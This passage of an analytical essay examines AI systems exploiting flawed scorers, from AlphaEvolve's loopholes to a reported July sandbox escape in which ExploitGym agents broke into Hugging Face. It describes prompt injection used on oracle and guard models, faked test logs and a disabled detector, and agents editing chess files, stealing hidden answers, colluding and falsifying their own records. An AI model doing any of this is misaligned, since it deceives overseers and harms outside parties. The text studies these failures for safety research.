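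The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor at all times. For a three-dimensional version with two turns, they represented the sofa as a cloud of points, broke the path into very small movements, and checked which points stayed inside throughout. Standard software for intersecting solid shapes was unsuitable because it was slow and accumulated errors over thousands of intersections.

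With these precautions, AlphaEvolve found a flat sofa whose area is within 0.02 percent of the largest possible. Its three-dimensional sofa has a volume of at least 1.81, and the researchers' best estimate is 1.84. They estimate the two earlier candidates at about 1.74 and 1.77. The cautious lower bound of 1.81 is less than 2 percent below the best estimate and still larger than both earlier candidates.

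In some problems, the scorer has to approximate a smooth curve with a finite number of pieces, and the researchers let AlphaEvolve choose how many. Tao reports that this worked quite well as long as the scorer was conservative, meaning that the score allowed for the possible error in the approximation. Without that allowance, AlphaEvolve would normally have an incentive to pick the number whose error most favored its score.

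A scorer can tolerate small errors without creating a loophole. For the 593 touching spheres in 11 dimensions, the researchers accepted a total overlap of less than about 10⁻²⁰, because they could then prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby. They had no such proof for some of their spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere chosen so that each of a range of polynomials has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. For these, they accepted any error below 10⁻⁸, described the results as high-precision candidates, and left the proof for later. Nothing suggests that these designs are wrong, but they rely on a numerical cutoff, as the first polygon scorer did.

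### Programs that question other language models

In two further experiments, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve's programs send questions to other language models. In the first, a guessing game, a program earned 1,000 units for each hidden mathematical function it identified. It could spend 1 unit to get a function's value at a point, or 10 units to send a simple question to an "oracle", a language model that had access to the function and instructions never to reveal it completely. It could also spend 10 units to get help, such as writing search code, from a second model without access to the function. The game ended after five wrong answers.

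At first the programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function repeated itself, and passed the answers to the second model. Later programs phrased their questions so that the oracle sometimes restated the whole formula while explaining its answer, which meant a 10-unit question could get an answer worth 1,000. After that, the best programs competed on how quickly they could get the oracle to restate the formula.

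The researchers used a weak oracle to keep costs down. They tested each program on about a hundred functions, with several questions per function, so a single evaluation took hundreds of calls to a language model. They fixed the leak by allowing only "yes" or "no" as a reply and counting anything else as "yes". The oracle still got many answers wrong, especially on complicated functions. The final program beat a version that couldn't consult language models, but it was less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

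The other experiment used a logic puzzle. Three guards stand before three doors, which hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind Door A. The player doesn't know which guard is which and may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Picking a door at random earns $70 on average.

The player can always find the $110 by asking a guard what he *would* answer if asked whether the money is behind Door A. Suppose it is. The liar would answer the plain question with "no", so he lies about that and says "yes". The truthful guard also says "yes", and so does the third guard, who either lies at both levels or at neither. Any guard's answer is therefore reliable, so the player only needs to ask about Door A and then, if necessary, about Door B.

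AlphaEvolve found this strategy within minutes of finding its first useful question. It earned only $83 on average because the cheap language models playing the guards couldn't reliably work through a question about a hypothetical answer. AlphaEvolve's notes identified this as the bottleneck, and clearer wording raised the average to $94.

AlphaEvolve then proposed in its notes to attack the simulation instead of playing within the puzzle's rules. The next programs urged the guards to drop their assigned characters and earned $96, $98 and $103. The last program claimed authority to suspend those characters and earned $110 in all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

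That program doesn't solve the puzzle, because it ends with a plain question that a guard who really always lied would answer falsely. The strategy that averaged $83 does solve it, so the scorer ranked a wrong solution above a right one. The search moved away from the correct strategy because the guards had already broken the rules by giving answers that their characters would not have given.

In this game, the programs could only ask two questions and open a door. But the questions were in ordinary language, and the models that received them were part of the system that produced the score. A message could change how that system behaved, which no move in Go can do.

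### Were the tricks new?

People had been writing for years about the trick that defeated the guards. AlphaEvolve's notes called it by its usual name, "prompt injection", which means text that gets a language model to abandon its instructions. Collapsing points into a cluster and exploiting a sampled integral are also well known to people who use numerical optimization. The spacing of the 100 networks may have been new, but it worked for an elementary reason, which is that a straight line between two points on an arch passes beneath the arch.

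Meanwhile, some of AlphaEvolve's new results did what the researchers wanted. For example, it found a valid way to pack 11 unit cubes into a larger cube with sides of about 2.895, beating the previous record of 2.912.

In these cases, novelty and unintended behavior each occurred without the other. Even an unoriginal trick was enough to exploit a gap in the scorer, and an original construction was harmless when there was no gap to exploit. Nobody has measured how original AlphaEvolve's exploits were as a group, so this conclusion rests on a handful of examples.

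Older search systems found loopholes even though they had no language model and no human text to learn from. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects stories from researchers who evolved programs and simulated creatures by random variation and selection. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move fast, and some grew tall and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. He fixed this by letting each creature collapse before the measurement began.

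The collection also describes GenProg, a program that repairs software bugs by evolution. Its scorer compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. Many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, but when the researchers inspected them by hand, they found that the candidates were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the scorer gave full marks when there was nothing to compare.

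In one case from the collection, Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly when they received the test's distinctive inputs and quickly elsewhere. When he made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, at random, so some of them still passed the test. He finally solved the problem by monitoring their speed in the main environment.

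### Two systems from 2025

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced its AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. The system used language models and evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors, and the company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for some operations. Within about a day, outside programmers found that one program with a reported 150-fold speedup was about three times slower than the standard version.

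The scorer was supposed to check that each program's output was correct, but it left the right answer in the computer's memory, where a program could use it without doing the calculation. Sakana acknowledged that its system had bypassed the correctness check in some cases and had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company tightened the scorer and said it would revise its results.

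The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in a May 2025 paper of the same name, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that do well on programming tests. Some versions claimed to have run tests that they had never run and produced false logs of the results. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored its attempts using markers in the logs that showed when a tool had really run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, which disabled the detector without fixing the problem. The researchers caught this because they kept a record of every change. They emphasize this record, which people can read, as the safeguard, rather than a fix to the scorer.

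The Darwin Gödel Machine had more ways to exploit loopholes than AlphaEvolve did on the polygon problem, because it could edit the code that produced the evidence about its own behavior. GenProg's candidates had similar freedom because they could delete files.

### How cheap were the loopholes to find and fix?

The loopholes arguably did little harm, because someone noticed them, changed a few lines of the scorer and ran the search again. AlphaEvolve's record in mathematics gives this view considerable support. Setting up a whole problem usually took only a few hours, so the typical repair can't have been a large task, and the researchers reported no false theorem caused by an exploit. Mathematics also has a second safeguard. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says that any AI method for mathematical discovery needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies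 the result.

But Tao and his colleagues were unusually well placed to notice these exploits. They are leading mathematicians who wrote many of the scorers themselves. In the network problem they knew the exact answer in advance, and in the overlap problem they knew an upper limit that no valid score could exceed. An exploit is easy to recognize when it produces an impossible score, but one that only slightly beats the record would look like a discovery. Some of AlphaEvolve's real improvements, such as the one on Erdős's problem about overlapping sets, are that small. Distinguishing such a gain from a numerical error of the same size requires an exact or conservative check.

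The AI CUDA Engineer case fits the reply less well. Outsiders who happened to run the code detected the false speedup quickly, but only after the company had announced the results. The claimed speedup was also large enough, at 150-fold, to draw scrutiny, and a false speedup of 10 percent might have lasted much longer.

Fixing a scorer can also make it slower or more expensive to run. A program search scores thousands of candidates or more, so designers have a strong incentive to keep each evaluation fast and inexpensive, and such evaluations tend to have more loopholes. For one problem, the AlphaEvolve researchers compared a fast scorer that could be fooled by rounding errors with a slower, reliable one. In the guessing game and the guards puzzle, they used weak language models because they couldn't afford hundreds of calls to strong ones. Tao describes the human effort needed to design a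 scorer without loopholes as "non-trivial", even for problems with a precise mathematical statement.

Nobody seems to have counted how often the loopholes occurred. For the successes, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 23 of the 67 problems and matched it in 36, which leaves eight where it fell short. The paper and Tao's post together describe five exploits in some detail: the polygons, the overlapping functions, the networks, the oracle and the guards. Five is a minimum, because it leaves out any exploit that the researchers fixed without writing it up and any that they missed.

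## Language-model agents with wider freedom to act

In the puzzle with three guards, AlphaEvolve's programs could send messages to the models whose answers determined the programs' scores. Language-model agents usually have much more freedom. An agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command to a computer, reads the output and decides what to do next. The people who set the task have to control which files, programs and networks those commands can reach, and they sometimes get this wrong. By 2026 such models were also solving open problems in mathematics, so researchers can look for both discoveries and misconduct in the same systems.

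### Chess with access to the files

AlphaZero could only make legal moves, so even its strangest ideas in chess stayed within the rules. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, had language models play against the chess engine Stockfish on a computer where the models could also edit files. According to a summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 changed the stored position or other files in a substantial fraction of trials rather than lose. These are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, attempted such workarounds only after an explicit hint that normal play would not succeed.

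Replacing a bad position with a better one takes no insight into chess, and people must have thought of it long ago. The agents could do it because the setup relied on files they could change.

Whether the tampering counts as unintended depends partly on the instructions. A model with orders to win, and no chance of doing so by playing, could take the request to mean that any method will do. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* makes a related point about the design, which sets honesty against success and so documents only what models do when the two conflict. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to ordinary play until they got the hint, so a conflict of this kind doesn't always lead to tampering. (They may simply have been worse at noticing that they were losing, or that the files offered a way out.)

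*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested newer models in a range of environments and found the same kind of behavior in models from every leading company. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning raised the rate substantially, and so did letting them reason for longer. Standard countermeasures did not eliminate the behavior. In most of the environments, at least one model rarely used the exploit, which suggests that the tasks don't force models to cheat. The researchers had no access to the companies' training runs, so they couldn't tell whether the cheating came from exploits that training had rewarded or from a general style of reasoning.

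### Open problems with a strict checker

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, set up a mathematics test that gave agents plenty of freedom in how they worked but very little influence over how their work was judged. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalog of the problems that Paul Erdős posed, chose 68 open conjectures he considered among the hardest and most interesting. Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a $300 budget and a 72-hour limit. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five, at a cost of over $220,000 across all attempts.

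One of the five dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, which manages it with a smaller largest number. Erdős asked whether the largest number N in such a set of n numbers must always satisfy

N ≥ c × 2ⁿ

for some fixed positive c. In the two examples, N is 8/16 and 7/16 of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction got the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be made as small as anyone likes, so no c works and the conjecture is false.

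The outputs are novel by any reasonable standard, since none of the 68 problems had a known solution in August 2026, but this doesn't establish how original the ideas are. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warn in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solutions to open problems often rearrange existing techniques, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each agent had full use of a command line inside an isolated container without network access, and only the text of its proof left the container. A separate program then rechecked the proof from scratch and accepted it only if it proved exactly the stored statement without extra assumptions. The organization behind Lean designed this checker to withstand deliberate cheating.

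Bloom's list includes the polygon problem on which AlphaEvolve crowded its points together. That trick would fail here because a Lean proof would have to show that the distances are exactly equal, not just equal to ten decimal places. Astra did not solve the problem in Epoch's benchmark run or in its further attempts.

The formal statement itself could still contain a loophole. A mathematician has to confirm that it matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out in its coverage of other AI proofs. In Epoch's test, 50 of the statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

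Adamczewski and Bloom list six kinds of attack that their setup defeats, but they don't report in their results whether any model tried one. Astra's five solutions are therefore good evidence that it can do new mathematics, but weak evidence of how it would have behaved if it could have fooled the checker.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

By October 29, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions appeared on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough.

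These results have been checked much less uniformly than those in Epoch's test. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it has revised another fourteen. These are ordinary errors that any large batch of unrefereed papers would contain. International Business Times reports that an advisory group of mathematicians advised on the release but has not endorsed the findings, so Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* seems to be mistaken in describing the results as confirmed by the group.

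Outsiders can learn little about how OpenAI's unreleased model behaved while it worked. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the release includes abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families of results. OpenAI also withheld the prompts. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland would treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

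The one complaint that bears on conduct is about credit. After OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* appeared in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A proof checker can't detect this, because a proof built on borrowed ideas is still valid. The model doesn't deserve all the blame, since OpenAI's press release said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

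People at OpenAI had made a worse mistake in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then a vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found existing solutions in the literature, and Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE. The model's literature search was useful, and any misconduct was in the announcement.

### How able is a model that cheats?

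GPT-5.6 Sol solved nothing in Epoch's test, where it could not influence the checker. It had more success with the software tasks of METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating:

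| Attempts with cheating count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the longer tasks, so it must have flagged every attempt at those as cheating. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

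METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The technical details may have been new, but the idea was not. Some of the programs that Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer wrote had also used a correct answer that was left accessible to them. Both systems exploited access to something that the designers had meant to keep from them, and neither used a new strategy for the task itself.

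METR believes that its prompts and instructions can also influence how often a model cheats, so the rate it measured depends on the whole setup as well as the model.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behavior was so overt, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would therefore worry more if later models showed much less of this behavior, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

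### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, two weeks after METR published these findings, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to obtain a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

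The two main accounts differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that attempts to look up solutions online were a primary driver. METR concludes that the agents mostly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less. The order of events favors METR's version. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the flag, hoping to satisfy or fool this check.

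OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check, so a stolen flag would have been enough. OpenAI found that none of the extra effort improved the score.

This complicates the lesson from AlphaEvolve, where the usual remedy was a stricter scorer. The ExploitGym agents believed they faced a strict scorer, and they responded by trying to tamper with the scoring process, the target software and the records of their own actions. A stricter scorer helps much less if an agent can attack it, or thinks it can.

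Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made the problem worse. There were 198 of these among the 898 tasks, and some were impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. They made up 22 percent of all tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the board.

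*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tested models without access to their training records, but OpenAI could examine its own records and found that training had rewarded similar behavior. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original through a flaw in the setup, copied it, and earned a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems also became more frequent over a training run that contributed to the internal model. A poor scorer used in training weeks earlier had therefore helped cause the behavior.

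### New flaws and a familiar aim

Novelty and unintended behavior occurred together most clearly in the Hugging Face case. The agents found and combined several previously unknown security flaws, which are discoveries in much the same sense as a new cap set. They also used passwords and access keys that people had carelessly left in public, one of the oldest ways into a computer system. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' ability to find and exploit flaws, but the agents used it on targets that nobody had authorized.

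The cooperation among hundreds of agents is the best candidate for a new plan. METR reports that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group, and that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. OpenAI thinks the habit of cooperating came from training in which agents legitimately work together, and says the message board took the models outside their typical training conditions. In that respect, the board was a novel input that the agents had created themselves, as KataGo did when it helped build the ring of stones it later lost.

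Ignorance of the designers' wishes is not a good explanation. AlphaEvolve had no way of knowing what its 100 networks were for. The agents in July often recognized, as METR documents, that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, and they joined it anyway. In one passage OpenAI published, an agent calls the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and then returns to the goal of finding a solution.

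Their access still mattered a great deal. The agents escaped through a shared service that OpenAI had provided to let them install software. Epoch's agents had no network connection, and every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol on the Erdős problems ran out of budget. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the tasks were different, the internal model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and Epoch's results don't cover attempts to escape.

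In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running its agents with the software and standing instructions of its commercial products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

### Rates, self-reports and hard tests

These numbers don't give a reliable rate of misbehavior. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and the 1,200 on the message board were a few percent of them. But those agents did not each decide independently to misbehave, because they read each other's messages and many joined an effort already under way. Seven hundred agents in a single attack are closer to one incident than to seven hundred. The 1,200 figure also leaves out any agents that cheated without using the board.

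Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, the company whose models misbehaved. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, though METR says that the report notes any important redactions. METR also acknowledges that, in making judgment calls while drafting, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

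Even so, the outside investigation gave a less favorable picture than OpenAI's own account. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the records of an agent's actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR reports that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. The two statements may be compatible. METR has since called for independent investigations that would trace misbehavior to specific training runs. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months.

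Finally, these tests were unusually hard. Stockfish is far too strong for a language model to beat by playing fairly, and OpenAI gave some ExploitGym agents far more reasoning time than its products allow. OpenAI calls the July incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. These conditions are a fair reason not to expect such behavior from an agent doing routine work. That reason applies less to research, where the most valuable problems are unsolved and some may be impossible.

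## What the cases allow us to infer

AlphaGo and the agents that broke into Hugging Face both did things their developers hadn't foreseen. AlphaGo's unexpected moves helped it win at Go, as DeepMind wanted, but the agents attacked a company that had no part in the test. Writers on both sides of the debate over AI risk have touched on whether AlphaGo's record should reassure anyone about systems like these agents, and much of their disagreement is about which observations count as evidence.

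### The hopeful argument

The hopeful argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Capable systems have produced outputs far outside the human record.
2. Those outputs served the goal that the designers intended.
3. So novelty alone does not break a system's alignment with that goal, meaning its tendency to do what the designers want.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero took three days to invent advanced strategies that players had missed for millennia. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expects advanced AI to kill everyone on the present course, makes a similar point in *AGI Ruin* (2022). The first item in his list of dangers is that AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of self-play, and he concludes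 that human ability will not limit what AI can do.

The second premise is true of AlphaGo, AlphaZero and FunSearch, and of AlphaEvolve's results after its developers repaired their scorers. The conclusion follows, but it is weak, because a single harmless novelty is enough to show that novelty doesn't always bring misbehavior. The argument doesn't settle whether novelty makes misbehavior more likely, which is what someone about to deploy a system wants to know.

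The best-known optimists base their argument on how developers train AI and say little about board games. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) responds to the prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which AI abilities will suddenly extend to many new fields but good behavior will not. People often support this prediction with the example of human evolution, in which natural selection favored whatever spread our genes yet produced people who use contraception.

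Pope answers that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. Evolution changes only the genome, and for most of animal history everything an animal learned died with it. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion small updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one. Once culture passed on even a ten-thousandth of that learning, people advanced about 100,000 times faster than their genes did. AI developers don't discard learning on that scale, so they can't get a comparable leap by starting to keep it.

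He still thinks AI could improve quickly if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data. But he expects alignment techniques to mostly keep working through such jumps, and he thinks researchers can assess the risks by experimenting on current systems. If he is right about the experiments, the behavior of current systems is evidence about how future systems will behave.

Pope and Nora Belrose have put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they reject one popular reason for a higher figure, which is that training will probably produce a "schemer", an AI that hides its real aims until it can seize power. Some people infer this because there are more possible schemers than honest systems, since schemers could have almost any goal,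 whereas an honest system's motives must be benign.

Go gives Belrose and Pope some support. There are vastly more ways to play Go badly than to play it well, yet training found good play, so counting the possibilities is a poor guide to what training selects. This support is limited because training could reject bad play for losing, whereas a successful schemer would score as well as an honest system until it acted on its scheme.

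### The worried argument

The worried argument accepts the discoveries and questions what they can show:

1. The designers could score the goal exactly, and the systems could do little except pursue it.
2. A system in that position behaves well whether or not novelty is dangerous elsewhere.
3. So its good conduct says little about an agent with a loosely stated goal and access to the world.

Byrnes's (2025) review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, explains that AlphaZero could keep improving at chess because its built-in simulator, which included a checkmate detector, gave it perfect information about how games turn out. A proof checker such as Lean provides the same kind of feedback for formal mathematics, but nobody has anything like it for law, military strategy or running a business.

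When Byrnes wrote this, no AI had, as far as he knew, proved a long-standing conjecture by itself. GPT-6 Astra has since settled a conjecture from 1931. It could use Lean to check its proof, so the result fits his account.

Pope agrees with much of this. In the comments under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he says that a system can teach itself only where it is better at telling good outputs from bad than at producing good ones. Wins in games and mathematical results qualify because they are easier to check than to produce. Byrnes thinks this leaves out something important, that people can get better at judging ideas even without an outside check.

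Pope's condition is somewhat reassuring, because if systems surpass people mainly where checking is easy, their novel outputs will tend to appear where somebody can check them. However, a check on the result may not cover how the system got it. In the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the correct flag even if an agent had stolen it.

Byrnes also explains how novelty could cause trouble. He describes discovery as a loop in which people generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them. This loop gave people options that their ancestors never had, such as ice cream, video games and birth control. He calls this a "self-generated distribution shift", because people's own inventions (output novelty) moved them outside the range of situations in which their drives had developed (input novelty).

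He illustrates this with a fictional demigod called Ev, who designs humans to leave many descendants. She tests her design in Africa 100,000 years ago, finds that it works, and comes back in 2025. Byrnes concedes that she might be satisfied, since people still have children and may one day settle other worlds. He claims only that she would be surprised, and that developers who leave an AI to invent things unsupervised should expect surprises too.

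AlphaZero ran a loop of this kind, but none of its discoveries added a legal move to chess. They led only to new positions, and self-play trained it on those. An invention outside a game can create an action that didn't exist while the system was in training. This is probably the most important difference between a new Go move and a new technology, and we can't learn about it from any number of Go games.

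Yudkowsky's related point about oversight is that an AI smarter than its operators will consider options that they don't, and that the effects of its outputs depend on a world that nobody fully understands. He also argues, again citing human evolution, that training hard on even a simple, exact objective doesn't guarantee a system that pursues that objective in new circumstances. He thinks no reliable scorer exists for alignment, because an output can fool or replace the people who assign the scores.

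KataGo supports only part of this. It lost its ring-shaped groups despite an exact reward because it misjudged those positions, whereas Yudkowsky is worried about a system that competently pursues a different goal.

Byrnes also makes a good argument for the other side. People can usually say what they want long before they know how to bring it about. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for instance, but he knows he is against it. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to inventions that don't exist yet. He thinks this works best while people take part in each step of discovery, because they can give their opinion of every new option as it comes up. He expects developers eventually to let systems run the discovery process alone, and he leans pessimistic about what would follow.

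### What a clean record is worth

A record of good behavior supports the hopeful view only if it would have been less likely on the worried view. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

ratio = probability of the record if the hopeful view is right / probability of the record if the worried view is right

Suppose, for illustration, that inventive systems misbehave in 30 percent of the tasks that allow it under the worried view, and never under the hopeful view. In a task where misbehavior is impossible, a clean result is certain under both views. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and it is still 1 after a thousand such tasks.

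Suppose a system has the opportunity to misbehave in 20 tasks and does not misbehave in any of them. The probability of this record is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, under the worried view and 1 under the hopeful view. The record therefore favors the hopeful view by about 1,250 to 1. A person who was 99 percent sure of the worried view should now be about 93 percent sure of the hopeful one.

By this calculation, 20 clean tasks with real opportunities to tamper are stronger evidence about tampering than all of AlphaZero's games, because each of those games has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

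The games do count against a narrower worry, that AlphaGo's strange moves served some goal of its own within the rules, because pursuing such a goal would probably have made it win less often. So whether a task "allows misbehavior" depends on the kind of misbehavior.

The figure of 1,250 also assumes that the tasks are independent and that examiners notice all misbehavior. If the 20 tasks are similar enough to count as only five independent ones, the ratio drops to about 6. If examiners miss half of the misbehavior, they would see it in only 15 percent of tasks under the worried view, and 20 clean tasks give a ratio of about 26. METR's concern that later models might learn to avoid detection applies to the second assumption.

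In any case, language-model agents are known to have misbehaved. A single confirmed case refutes the view that they never do, so a sensible optimist has to allow for some misbehavior, say in 1 percent of tasks. One incident in a randomly chosen task would then favor the worried view by 30 to 1. But the known incidents come from unusually hard tests and from cases that somebody thought worth reporting, not from randomly chosen tasks.

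### Theories that predict good behavior for now

Some versions of the worried view predict that we would see no misbehavior even where it is possible. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares imagines a team called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue goals described in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. The team concludes from this behavior that alignment was easy.

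In the sharp left turn, the scenario Pope was answering, one system becomes able to master fields far outside its training. Its abilities carry over to those fields, but its good behavior doesn't. Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at MIRI, attributes the difference to the fact that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons work everywhere. He sees no similar force pulling a system's goals toward the ones its designers prefer.

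If Soares is right, OpenMind's record was as likely as it would be if alignment were easy, so its likelihood ratio is 1. He makes the same point about squirrels in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023). They don't invent birth control, but that isn't substantial evidence about what they would do if they got smarter.

Pope replied in the comments that we can't validly infer anything about machine learning from biological evolution, because the causes of what happened in evolution don't appear in training. He also argued that a network can easily learn human values and connect them to its decisions, so developers would get an aligned system before they got one able to destroy civilization. If he is right about that order, OpenMind's good results are what we would expect to see from successful alignment.

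Soares's logic is sound, but a theory that predicts good behavior until it is too late is very hard to test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that he and Yudkowsky offer no theory that data could falsify. Soares had partly anticipated this objection. He named in advance some results that wouldn't persuade him, such as a language model's skill with moral questions, and he admitted that skeptics of his view are liable to stay skeptical until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might systems that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, though he couldn't say which levels. Byrnes similarly told a commenter that observing today's language models can't settle the dispute.

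If good conduct before the turn is almost no evidence about whether a turn is coming, then bad conduct, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, can't do much to confirm that one is. The break-in is much better evidence for the more ordinary claim that agents whose training rewarded exploits will look for more of them when they have the access. Researchers can test that claim on current systems, as Pope suggests.

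### Searching against an imperfect scorer

The likelihood calculation treats a system's tendency to misbehave as fixed. In a program search, the amount of searching matters as well. If each candidate has a probability p of exploiting a loophole, the chance that at least one of N independent candidates does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Let p be one in 100,000, again only as an illustration. The chance that at least one candidate is an exploit is about 1 percent among 1,000 candidates and over 99.99 percent among a million. If the exploit scores higher than every legitimate candidate, the search will select it. The same language model, with the same p, can therefore produce a legitimate result in a small search and an exploit in a large one.

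If no loophole exists, p is 0 and the formula gives 0 for any number of candidates. That is why FunSearch could go through about a million samples without producing a false cap set.

This is one way Goodhart's law arises. The law is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To see the effect on quality, suppose the quality of honest candidates follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer measures it correctly. One candidate in 100,000 is an exploit with a true quality of 0 and a score of 10. The search keeps whichever candidate scores highest.

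| Candidates | Chance that the search finds an exploit | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.0 |

More searching improves the result at first and then ruins it. The winner's average score still rises with each row of the table, so someone who watched only the score would see steady progress.

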